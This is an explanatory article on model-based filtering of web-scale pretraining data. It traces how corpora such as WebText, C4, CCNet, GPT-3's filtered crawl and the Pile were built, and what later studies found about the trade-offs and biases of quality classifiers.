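# Model-based filtering of web-scale pretraining data

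## Web crawls, training compute and the job of a filter

Model-based filtering uses a trained model, usually a small one that takes little compute to run, to select web pages for a language model's training data. Language models learn mostly from text that crawlers copy from the web, and developers discard most of that text before training. They remove some of it with hand-written rules and deduplication. The filtering model then scores each remaining page, and developers drop the pages that score below a cutoff.

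The remaining pages are used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large text corpus. Given the words "the capital of France is", for example, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the token that came next in the corpus gets a slightly higher probability. Later stages use far less text to teach the model to answer questions and follow instructions.

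The loss measures a model's progress as its average error in predicting text. It is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so this model has a perplexity of 4. Bits per byte is the total error, in base-2 logarithms, divided by the length of the text in bytes, which makes it possible to compare models that split text into different tokens.

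Loss is a poor way to compare datasets, though. A corpus that consisted of one sentence repeated a million times would push the loss close to zero, and the model would have learnt one sentence. Researchers therefore look at downstream performance, the trained model's results on tasks other than predicting its own training text. Three benchmarks recur:

- MMLU: exam-like multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%.
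- ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge): multiple-choice science questions from school exams.
- HellaSwag: a common-sense test in which the model picks the likeliest ending for a short description of an everyday event.

### Common Crawl

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages run by a nonprofit. Its crawler has collected pages since 2008, according to Common Crawl's *About* page. Common Crawl's *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data* puts the total at over 300 billion pages. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

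Common Crawl publishes a snapshot about once a month. *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes the latest, which holds 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts. Only 768 million of the addresses were new. The crawler had visited the other two thirds before, so a dataset that pools many snapshots contains many pages several times.

*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026), a study by Common Crawl staff, treats the archive as a series of partial samples from a changing population of web addresses. The crawler's settings also shape each sample before any filter runs. The crawler gives priority to sites near the core of the web's link structure, obeys site owners' opt-outs, and cuts off very long pages (at 1 MiB until March 2025, at 5 MiB since).

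Each snapshot comes in several file formats, including WARC and WET. WARC files hold the raw response from each website, including the full HTML, the code a browser uses to draw the page. WET files hold plain text that Common Crawl has already extracted from that HTML. In the November 2026 snapshot, the compressed WARC files take up 87.78 TiB and the WET files 6.03 TiB, about 7% as much, which makes WET a tempting starting point.

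The extraction leaves in unwanted text, such as menus. Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) accurately describes WET files as the body text of pages without HTML code or images, but a page's body includes its menus. The sample in Common Crawl's *Get Started* guide, taken from Wikipedia's article on Saturn, opens with "Jump to content", "Main menu" and "move to sidebar", and later includes "Donate" and "Upload file".

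Wikipedia pages have less clutter than commercial pages, which typically add advertising, cookie notices and links to other articles. The same template surrounds every page on a commercial site, so a crawler that fetches ten thousand pages also fetches ten thousand copies of the menu. Text also repeats across sites. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues list aggregators, mirrors and templated pages as the usual causes in *The FineWeb Datasets*, a study of building a corpus from 96 Common Crawl snapshots.

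### From crawl to corpus

Corpus builders turn this archive into training text in a fairly settled order, starting with text extraction. A program such as trafilatura or resiliparse keeps the blocks of raw HTML that seem to hold the main content and drops the rest. Many corpus builders skipped this step and started from WET files, which made the models trained on them measurably worse. Speed also matters when the input is billions of pages. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) chose resiliparse for *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), a benchmark for training data, because it ran eight times as fast as trafilatura with similar results.

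The next step is language identification. A small classifier estimates which language a page is in, and the builder keeps pages that score high enough for the language wanted. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues set the threshold at 0.65 for English. The pipeline in *CORTEX* (2026) checks language three times, first quickly during extraction, then with fastText (a simple, very fast text classifier also used for quality filtering), and finally within the quality score, which is lowered for text in the wrong language.

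The next step applies heuristic rules, which are hand-written tests for keeping or dropping a page or a line. They typically set a minimum number of words, limit repeated characters, or require common words such as "the". Google built the C4 corpus in 2019 from a single snapshot, keeping only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and dropping any page that contained a word from a list of "bad words". Penedo and colleagues started with a blocklist of adult sites and the rules DeepMind had written for its MassiveText corpus. After this filtering, their 96 snapshots came to roughly 36 trillion tokens.

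Deduplication then removes identical or nearly identical text, usually with MinHash, a technique that finds near-copies without comparing every pair of pages. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each snapshot separately, 20 trillion tokens remained. Further rules reduced this to the 15 trillion tokens in the published FineWeb corpus.

The quality classifier usually runs after these steps, on pages that are already in the right language, reasonably clean and mostly distinct. It can still remove a larger share of the text than any earlier step. FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as highly educational, has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb's 15 trillion.

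The last step is mixing the web text with sources from outside the crawl, such as program code, mathematics or encyclopaedias. The mix for *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small model whose makers documented the whole training run, contains about 450 billion tokens. Roughly 80% of it is web text from two ready-made corpora, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline (Li and colleagues' corpus), and the rest is code, mathematics and scientific papers. The makers relied on the filtering already done for each corpus and did no deduplication of their own, so a page in both web corpora appears twice in the mix.

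### How a quality classifier scores a page

To train a quality classifier, its builder collects a reference set of "good" text and a random sample of the crawl. Li and colleagues used about 400,000 documents, half from each set. The classifier learns to tell which set a page came from. For a new page, it outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the page belongs with the reference set. The builder runs the classifier over the whole pool of crawled text and drops every page that scores below a cut-off.

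The random sample contains good pages as well as bad ones, all under the same label. So the score measures how much a page resembles the reference set compared with an ordinary page of the crawl. With piles of equal size, an ideal classifier gives a page x the score

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + c(x)),

where r(x) is how frequent such pages are in the reference set and c(x) how frequent they are in the crawl. A kind of page that is ten times as common in the reference set scores 10/11, or 0.91. One that is equally common in both scores 0.5. Nothing in the procedure tests whether the reference pages are any good for training; that is an assumption the builder brings. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) is careful on this point and defines quality as a classifier's predicted usefulness for pretraining, which in turn only stands in for benchmark results. Some classifiers learn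 from page-by-page ratings instead of two piles, but the end of the process is the same: a score for each page and a cut-off.

The retention rate is the share of the pool that the filter keeps. Suppose the pool is 1,000 pages of 600 tokens each, and the builder wants to keep 10%. The builder sorts the pages by score and keeps the top 100. The cut-off is then the score of the hundredth page, which could be 0.31 or 0.04.

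Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 pages would help the model, and that 70 of them are in the top 100. The filter raises the share of helpful pages from 15% to 70%, but it discards 80 helpful pages, more than it keeps. A looser cut at 20% might keep 100 of the 150, but only half of the pages in that set would be helpful. Which cut is better depends on how much text the model will be trained on. The table gives the average number of helpful pages the model is trained on in a short run of 100 pages and in a longer run of 400.

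| Retention rate | Pages kept | Helpful pages kept | Helpful pages in a 100-page run | Helpful pages in a 400-page run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 1,000 | 150 | 15 | 60, once each |
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 50 | 100, twice each |
| 10% | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70, four times each |

The strict filter is much better for the short training run. For the long run, the choice depends on how much a model still gains from training on the same page a second, third or fourth time, which only experiments can determine.

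### Selection under a fixed budget

Real training runs face the same trade-off, and the budget there is compute, the number of arithmetic operations the developer can pay for. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. This estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, derives it. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to compute its prediction, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how the parameters should change, adds about 4 more because it needs gradients for both the weights and the inputs. The formula leaves out the multiplications that compare the tokens of a passage with one another. These add only about 4% for a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and passages of 2,048 tokens, which are typical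 dimensions for about 7 billion parameters.

The largest scale in Li and colleagues' benchmark is a model of 6.9 billion parameters that trains on 276 billion tokens:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (276 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.1 × 10²² operations.

Li and colleagues put this at 7,300 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor, or ten months of continuous use of one chip. The pool they provide for that scale has 15.7 trillion tokens, so the run can use less than 2% of it. Those tokens have to be selected somehow, and a random sample would be average web text.

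The DCLM pipeline comes close to that figure. It reduced a full pool of 240 trillion tokens to the 3.8 trillion of DCLM-Baseline, or 1.6%, although the classifier at the end kept 10% of the documents that reached it. Rules and deduplication account for the difference, so a retention rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. Keeping 1.6% of 15.7 trillion tokens would leave about 250 billion, slightly less than the training run uses.

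How many tokens a run should read is a question that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, answered with a rule of thumb. They fixed the compute budget and asked how to divide it between a bigger model and more text. After training over 400 models, they fitted the final loss with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable, the second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit. The lowest loss for a given budget came from raising N and D in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

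They then tested the prediction at full size. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%. The rule has held up. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the ratio of tokens to parameters stays near 20 under three ways of counting the original models' parameters, even though the counts differ by up to 15.2%.

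For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the rule gives 138 billion tokens, half of the 276 billion above. When D is 20N, compute is 120N², so 100 times as much compute calls for 10 times as many tokens.

The fitted formula accounts for the number of tokens but not their content. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated its constants on one data mixture, and a different mixture can give a different curve. A filter can take advantage of this by improving the mixture. Training compute, 6ND, grows in proportion to the number of parameters or tokens, but replacing poor tokens with better ones leaves it unchanged and adds only the compute needed to score the pool. Hoffmann and colleagues speculated that ever larger datasets would help only if the data were of high quality.

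Many developers now deliberately train far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. A small model trained on a great deal of text costs more to train but less to run, which pays off when it will serve many users. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Meta's Llama 3 8B, trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, or 15 trillion tokens. A run of that length on DCLM-Baseline alone would go through the corpus about four times, which is the 400-page case in the table. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) kept 45% of its web tokens, with a production run expected to go well beyond the scale of its tests.

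## 2019–2020: from pages linked on Reddit to classifiers for Common Crawl

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of web text that Reddit users had in effect picked out. Most earlier language models had learned from one kind of writing, such as news articles, Wikipedia or novels. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wanted text from as many fields as possible because they expected a large enough model to learn tasks from examples in ordinary prose, such as sentences in their corpus that quote a French phrase and then translate it into English.

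Radford and colleagues decided against using Common Crawl, although it was far larger than any corpus then in use. In their first experiments, they found that a large share of its documents were unintelligible, a problem Trinh and Le had reported in 2018. Trinh and Le had avoided the problem by training only on the documents most similar to their target test, a set of pronoun puzzles, but Radford and colleagues did not want to choose text with a particular test in mind.

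Radford and colleagues relied on Reddit users to filter web pages. They collected every outside link posted on the site that had received at least 3 karma, a score that rises with users' upvotes and falls with their downvotes. This gave 45 million links. They extracted the text, removed duplicates and did some further cleaning. They also removed Wikipedia, because many language-modelling tests draw on it. The resulting corpus, WebText, contained slightly over 8 million documents, none from links posted after December 2017. Its 40 gigabytes come to roughly 10 billion tokens, at about four bytes per token.

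The threshold of three karma was low, and Radford and colleagues treated it only as a rough sign that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny", not as a measure of accuracy or good prose. GPT-2 then set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without any training on them. However, it was also much larger than its predecessors, and the paper did not compare it with an equally large model trained on Common Crawl, so we cannot tell from these results how much the choice of text contributed.

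OpenAI did not release WebText, but others rebuilt it. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *OpenWebText*, started from a public list of Reddit posts. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2021), they dropped pages that were not in English, near-duplicates and anything shorter than 128 tokens, and ended with 38 gigabytes. A second copy, OpenWebText2, covers links posted from 2005 to April 2020 whose scores, added up over all the posts that shared them, total at least 3. That rule and deduplication cut 69.5 million pages to 17.1 million, or 66 gigabytes of text.

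Fifteen years of Reddit links thus produced less than twice as much text as WebText. GPT-2 could already have benefited from more training, since all four sizes of the model were still improving on WebText when OpenAI stopped training them.

### C4: rules written by hand

Google's researchers started from Common Crawl itself. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced the T5 model, they took the pre-extracted text of the April 2019 snapshot. Most of it was not natural language at all but menus, error messages, gibberish and repeated text. They cleaned it with these rules:

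- Keep a page only if a language detector gives English a probability of at least 0.99.
- Keep a line only if it ends in a full stop, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark.
- Drop lines of fewer than three words and pages of fewer than five sentences.
- Drop any page that contains a word from a public list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words.
- Drop any line that contains the word "Javascript", since many pages carry a warning to switch it on.
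- Drop any page that contains the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket, which is common in program code and rare in prose.
- Where the same three sentences in a row occur more than once in the corpus, keep one copy.

The rule about line endings removes much of the menu text. It drops "Home", "Contact us" and "Add to basket" because they have no closing punctuation, and keeps the paragraph beneath them. The same rule strips the ingredients from a recipe and most of the lines from a poem. The bad-words rule removes whole pages, so it discards a page of medical advice with one listed word as well as pornography.

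The result was the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which is about 750 gigabytes. The language check alone left 6.1 terabytes of English text, so the other rules removed 88% of it.

The researchers then measured the effect of the rules. They trained a separate model of about 220 million parameters on each of several corpora, for 34 billion tokens each time, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on worked examples) for each test. The tests included GLUE and SuperGLUE, which are collections of language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

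| Training text | Size | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 745 GB | 83.28 | 80.88 | 71.36 |
| C4 with only the language check | 6.1 TB | 81.46 | 78.78 | 68.04 |
| C4 rules, Reddit-linked pages only | 17 GB | 84.03 | 81.42 | 71.40 |
| C4, news sites only | 35 GB | 83.83 | 80.39 | 72.38 |
| Wikipedia | 16 GB | 81.85 | 81.29 | 68.01 |
| Wikipedia and books | 20 GB | 83.65 | 82.08 | 73.24 |

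The rules helped on every test, including summarisation and translation, which the table leaves out. The text without them scored lowest on every test except SuperGLUE, where Wikipedia alone scored 0.03 points lower. The rules were still useful in 2024, when Penedo and colleagues were building FineWeb. C4 still beat their own data on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. They tried its rules one at a time, and the one about closing punctuation gave the largest gain.

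The rest of the table is harder to interpret. Pretraining on Wikipedia and books gave a higher SuperGLUE score than pretraining on C4, almost entirely because of one reading test, MultiRC, on which the share of exact answers rose from 26% to 51%. Fiction is the largest source of MultiRC's passages. News text likewise helped on a test about news articles. The researchers concluded that pretraining on text from the same field as a test improves the score on that test, which they called unsurprising but unsatisfying for anyone who wants a general model.

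The Reddit row is the most relevant to later filters. Its corpus was more than 40 times smaller than C4 but matched or slightly beat it outside translation, where it was slightly behind. The training run went through the smaller corpus about eight times, which seems to do little harm. In a separate test, shrinking C4 until the model read it 64 times lowered the GLUE score only from 83.28 to 82.87, while 1,024 repeats lowered it to 79.55.

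The researchers first kept only the C4 pages whose addresses appeared on OpenWebText's list. This left about 2 gigabytes, because most web pages are never posted on Reddit. To reach 17 gigabytes, the researchers had to go through twelve months of Common Crawl. A list of links cannot be used to assess pages that nobody has posted. Filtering the whole crawl for quality required a score that a program could compute for any page, based on Reddit users' choices or some other sample of good text.

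### CCNet: scoring pages with a model of Wikipedia

Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues at Facebook (2019) wanted a method that would work in many languages. Reddit links and C4's rules were unsuitable because both were made for English, but Wikipedia exists in hundreds of languages. In *CCNet*, they trained a small language model on the Wikipedia of each of 48 languages and scored each crawled page by how well the model for its language predicted it.

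The small model was a 5-gram model, which estimates a token's probability from the four tokens before it by counting how often such sequences occur in its training text. Smoothing gives some probability to sequences absent from that text. Each snippet's score is its perplexity. If the model gives a snippet's four tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1, their product is 0.0001 and the perplexity is 0.0001^(−1/4) = 10. A string of search keywords might instead get 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.001, for a product of 10⁻¹² and a perplexity of 1,000. Low perplexity means that the text resembles Wikipedia, at least over stretches of five tokens.

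The model needs little enough compute to run on ordinary processors. Wenzek and colleagues first removed repeated paragraphs, which made up 70% of a snapshot's text, then identified each page's language and computed its perplexity. Processing a snapshot took about nine hours on 5,000 processor cores. The February 2019 snapshot yielded 532 billion tokens of English, over 50 times as many as WebText.

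Wenzek and colleagues sorted the pages of each language by perplexity and split them into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail. The boundaries differ between languages because a model trained on a small Wikipedia gives different perplexities from one trained on a large one. News and other well-written prose mostly landed in the head, while lists of keywords had high perplexity. The tail also contained good text whose vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. For that reason, they published the sorted text without deleting anything based on the score, and left users to choose which parts to use.

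Other projects did delete text. Facebook's XLM-R, a model for 100 languages, was trained on a corpus called CC-100. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) describes filtering Common Crawl with language models, following CCNet's approach. Accounts of the exact rule differ. Penedo and colleagues describe CC-100 as keeping only low-perplexity text, but according to a 2021 account, text with very low perplexity was also dropped.

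Wenzek and colleagues tested the score in two ways. They first trained fastText word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) separately on the head, middle and tail, and tested them on analogies such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to what?". The head, middle and tail vectors scored 77.9, 74.2 and 62.0 in English, and 65.3, 62.8 and 59.9 in Polish. This is a clean comparison, but it concerns word vectors, not language models. They then trained BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, on either Wikipedia or the head of the crawl, and tested whether it could tell if one sentence follows from another. The model trained on crawl text scored higher, with 85.0 against 82.8 in English, where the two corpora were of similar size, and 64.3 against 57.3 in Urdu, where Wikipedia has very little text.

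Text chosen for its similarity to Wikipedia was therefore better training material than Wikipedia. However, the second test did not include a model trained on unsorted crawl text, so it is stronger evidence for using crawl text than for using the score to select it.

### GPT-3's classifier

OpenAI returned to Common Crawl the following year for GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. OpenAI had found that unfiltered or lightly filtered Common Crawl was worse than curated text, so it filtered the crawl with a classifier. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes the method.

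The classifier was a simple logistic regression model. Its positive training examples came from WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from the web, and its negative examples came from raw Common Crawl.

OpenAI turned each document into numbers with two standard tools from Spark, a system for processing large datasets. The tokenizer splits the text into lower-case words. The second tool, HashingTF, assigns each word to one of a fixed number of slots by a formula and counts how many words fall into each slot. This avoids having to store a dictionary, at the price that unrelated words sometimes share a slot. The classifier has a weight w for each slot, learned from the two piles, and computes

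z = b + w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the counts and b is a constant. Words that are commoner in the reference texts get positive weights, and words that are commoner in the raw crawl get negative ones. A total of 2.2 gives a score of 0.9, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of −2.2 gives 0.1. Only the counts matter, so a page with its words shuffled would have the same score as the original.

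CCNet's 5-gram model takes word order into account, but it is trained only on reference texts, so it can rank pages differently from a classifier that also learns from the crawl. Suppose a politely worded casino advertisement and a chemistry lecture are the same length. Pages like the advertisement make up 2 in a million of the reference texts and 20 in a million of the crawl, while pages like the lecture make up 1 in a million of the reference texts and 0.1 in a million of the crawl. A model of the reference texts alone would score the advertisement higher. The ideal classifier compares the two frequencies, so it gives the advertisement 2/(2 + 20), or 0.09, and the lecture 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91.

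In *Rethinking KenLM*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) found that a 5-gram-style model trained only on good text let through a page promoting online roulette. They fixed this by adding a second model trained on spam and tweets.

OpenAI did not simply keep the pages with the highest scores. It kept or dropped each page at random, with better odds for higher scores. The appendix gives the rule as a line of code, which keeps a document if

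np.random.pareto(9) > 1 − score.

The left side draws a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. There is a catch in the name. The classical Pareto distribution starts at 1, and since 1 − score is never more than 1, a draw from it would beat the threshold every time and the rule would keep every page. But NumPy, the Python library that supplies this function, draws from a shifted version, also called the Lomax distribution, that starts at 0. For that version the chance of a draw larger than x is (1 + x)^(−α), where α is the number in the brackets. Putting in x = 1 − score and α = 9 gives

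chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)^(−9).

For three scores this works out as follows:

- A page that scores 0.9 has a chance of 1.1^(−9), or about 42%.
- A page that scores 0.5 has a chance of 1.5^(−9), or about 2.6%.
- A page that scores 0.1 has a chance of 1.9^(−9), or about 0.3%.

The rule always keeps a page that scores 1, and it keeps a page that scores 0 with probability 1 in 512. Suppose that out of 1,000 pages, 100 score 0.9, 200 score 0.5 and 700 score 0.1. On average the rule keeps 42 of the first group, 5 of the second and 2 of the third, or about 50 pages. Keeping only the top-scoring 5% would have taken all 50 from the first group.

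OpenAI deliberately included some documents that did not look like the reference texts, while taking mostly high-scoring ones. It set α to 9 to match the distribution of the classifier's scores on WebText. Not all WebText pages had top scores, so a strict cutoff would have produced a more uniform corpus than WebText.

The raw data was 45 terabytes of compressed text from 41 monthly snapshots between 2016 and 2019. Filtering left 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. The 570 gigabytes must also be a compressed size, because it works out to 1.4 bytes per token and English web text normally takes about four. About 1.3% of the text therefore survived. Deduplication accounts for little of the loss, since it shrank the datasets by only 10% on average. Some of the removed text was probably in other languages, because the reference texts were mostly English and the appendix mentions no separate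 language check.

The reference texts also went into the training mix, and OpenAI sampled them more heavily than their size warranted.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of training mix | Passes in a 300-billion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2, an enlarged WebText | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

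GPT-3's training used less than half of the crawl text that had passed the filter, but went through Wikipedia more than three times. OpenAI described this as accepting a little overfitting (learning the particular texts too closely) in return for better data. On average, a token from WebText2 was used over six times as often as a token from the filtered crawl, which suggests that OpenAI had only limited trust in its classifier.

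OpenAI's published evidence for the filter is one sentence, which reports without figures that it lowered the loss on a range of text samples from outside the training distribution. OpenAI released neither the data nor the classifier, so later researchers worked from the description. One reconstruction, made for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) to find out whose writing such a filter favours, distinguished reference texts from crawl pages with 91.7% accuracy, which measures only how different the two sets of text are.

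### The Pile

EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers who wanted an open counterpart to GPT-3's data, built the first widely used public corpus with a filter of this type. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman et al., 2021) combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, court opinions, code, patents and books, into 825 gibibytes of text. The largest source is Pile-CC, a filtered portion of Common Crawl, at 227 gibibytes.

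Gao and colleagues thought that earlier projects had filtered the wrong input. The crawl data for GPT-3 and CCNet came from WET files, which include menus and page footers. A filter that keeps or drops whole pages cannot remove the menu from a good page. C4's rules can remove parts of a page, but Gao and colleagues considered several of them too aggressive. They went back to the raw HTML and extracted the text with jusText, which they chose after looking over the output of several extractors. It discards more text than many of the others, but Common Crawl was so large that they could accept the loss. They needed only 22 of the 3,679 chunks they had divided it into.

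The Pile used GPT-3's method with a different classifier, fastText, set to look at pairs of neighbouring words as well as single ones. It tried both the full dataset and OpenWebText2 alone as the reference set, and settled on OpenWebText2 because a classifier trained on the full dataset was not sensitive enough. It also used the same random keep rule, but with α at 3 instead of 9, a value chosen only to bring the text down to the size needed. This kept 24% of the pages, where α = 9 would have kept 6%.

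With α = 3, the filter is mild. It keeps 75% of pages that score 0.9, 30% of those that score 0.5, 15% of those that score 0.1, and 12.5% of those that score 0. The rule therefore amounts to a random 12.5% sample of all pages, plus a further 11.5% that depends on the score. Roughly half of Pile-CC is what a random sample of the extracted text would have supplied. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), a follow-up, trained a model at each of six values of α to test whether stricter filtering helped.

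### Likeness to trusted text

All of these filters rest on the assumption that a model does better when its training text resembles a small set of trusted documents, which *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) disputes. Developers usually used whatever trusted text was at hand, such as Wikipedia, which had editors, books, which had publishers, and WebText, which was selected using Reddit users' votes. Through GPT-3's classifier, those votes helped determine which 400 billion tokens were kept from Common Crawl. Other developers adopted the method with small changes. Nait Saada and colleagues list Meta's LLaMA, which used Wikipedia as its reference, and Google's GLaM and PaLM, which used Wikipedia and books. In 2024, Li and colleagues still included Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and an approximation of GPT-3's mixture among the reference sets they compared.

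The belief was reasonable given the evidence from 2019 and 2020. Reddit-linked text had performed about as well as a corpus 40 times larger, and word vectors trained on CCNet's text got steadily better from its tail to its head. But Google's test used pages that people had linked to on Reddit, not pages that a classifier had scored as similar, and word vectors are much simpler models than GPT-3.

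To test the Pile, Gao and colleagues trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models, each on 40 gigabytes of text: one on the Pile, one on the English part of CC-100, and one on raw English text from Common Crawl's WET files. They then measured each model's loss on text held out from the Pile, in bits per byte, where lower is better. As expected, the model trained on the Pile did best, at 0.94. Surprisingly, the model trained on raw Common Crawl text scored 1.13, better than the 1.33 of the model trained on the carefully filtered CC-100.

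A model trained on CC-100 did worse than one trained on the raw crawl on 21 of the Pile's 22 components. The gap was largest on text least like an encyclopaedia, with losses of 1.65 against 0.93 on program code and 1.82 against 1.26 on scientific papers. The CC-100 model did better on two conventional tests, predicting the last word of a passage from a novel more accurately (49.7% against 43.8%) and reaching a lower perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. But the raw-crawl model had the lower loss on the Pile's own sample of Wikipedia (1.03 against 1.18), which is odd if the filter had taught the CC-100 model to write like Wikipedia.

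Gao and colleagues suspected that the perplexity filter had left CC-100 with too little variety by discarding text that was too unlike Wikipedia. They did not test this, and CC-100 also differs from the raw crawl in other ways, such as the removal of repeated paragraphs. They advised anyone who filtered Common Crawl after them to take care to preserve its diversity.

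## 2021–2024: doubts about classifiers and the case for rules and deduplication

The Pile's creators chose the strictness of their filter according to how much text they needed. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, by the Pile's first author, Leo Gao, then measured how strictness affects a trained model. Gao kept the Pile's type of classifier and its random keep rule, and built six training sets with different values of α, which controls strictness. The mildest setting discarded 41% of the pages and the strictest 93%. Every set held 40 gigabytes, because stricter filters processed more of the crawl. Gao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it on 13 tasks, most of them question answering and reading comprehension.

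Average accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. Several tasks showed no clear trend because scores stayed near chance or fluctuated. Most of the others also rose and then fell, but peaked at different levels of strictness. The strictest filter almost never produced the best model. All six models had the same amount of data, so the decline must have happened because the text itself became worse preparation for these tests.

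Gao's explanation was Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. Suppose a pool of 1,000 pages contains 100 real news reports, 100 machine-written imitations of news, 100 short stories and 700 pages of junk. A classifier trained on Reddit-linked text gives the reports and the imitations a score of 0.8 because they use the same vocabulary, and gives the stories 0.5 and the junk 0.1. Without a filter, 20% of the pages are good, namely the reports and the stories. Keeping the top 300 raises the share to 67%. Keeping only the top 200 lowers it to 50%, because that removes the stories but keeps the imitations.

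To check whether whole genres were disappearing in this way, Gao trained a second classifier to tell novels from OpenWebText and used it to measure how much of each filtered set resembled a novel. If the filter had removed only junk, that share should have risen as the filter got stricter. It stayed flat until the filter discarded about 60% of the crawl, then dropped sharply. The share of text resembling medical abstracts dropped even earlier. Both shares dropped before scores fell on the test closest to each genre.

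The experiment has limits, some of which Gao pointed out. It used one classifier and one reference set, and its error bars reflect the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs. It shows that a simple classifier can do harm when set to filter very strictly, and GPT-3's filter had discarded a larger share of its crawl than any setting in the test.

### Whose writing the filters removed

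A filter can remove certain groups' writing as well as certain genres. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* ran its reconstruction of GPT-3's classifier on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. The articles are all of one type, and each school's ZIP code links them to census data about the area.

The classifier scored school articles lower than professional news, as expected from its reference set. The team then used regression on 10,000 opinion pieces to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held constant. Compared with a piece about food, a piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher, and one about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

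A similar regression on the average scores of 968 schools found smaller effects. Any one of these differences went with a score about one point higher:

- a county with 14 percentage points more of its population in urban areas
- a ZIP code with 17 percentage points more college graduates among its adults
- home values twice as high
- a school with four times as many students

Together, the features in the regression explained only 14% of the variation between schools, but GPT-3's keep rule magnifies small differences in score. The estimated gap between an entirely urban county and an entirely rural one is about 7 points. If a rural article scores 0.50 and an urban one scores 0.57, their chances of being kept are 2.6% and 4.0%, making the urban article about one and a half times as likely to be kept.

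The team also compared the scores with human judgements of quality. Articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable scored no higher than articles from unreliable ones. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the examiners' marks barely predicted the classifier's score (a correlation of 0.12), but the essay question predicted it well. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate were far more likely to pass the filter than essays on whether to travel in a group, a question that tends to draw personal stories. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than both Pulitzer-winning non-fiction and amateur fan fiction.

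The team trained no language model, so the study shows which writing the filter would remove but not how much a model would lose as a result. The newspapers also all came from schools that used the same website template.

Hand-written rules can have the same fault. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without the rule that drops any page containing a listed "bad" word. The rule cut the corpus from 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, removing 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

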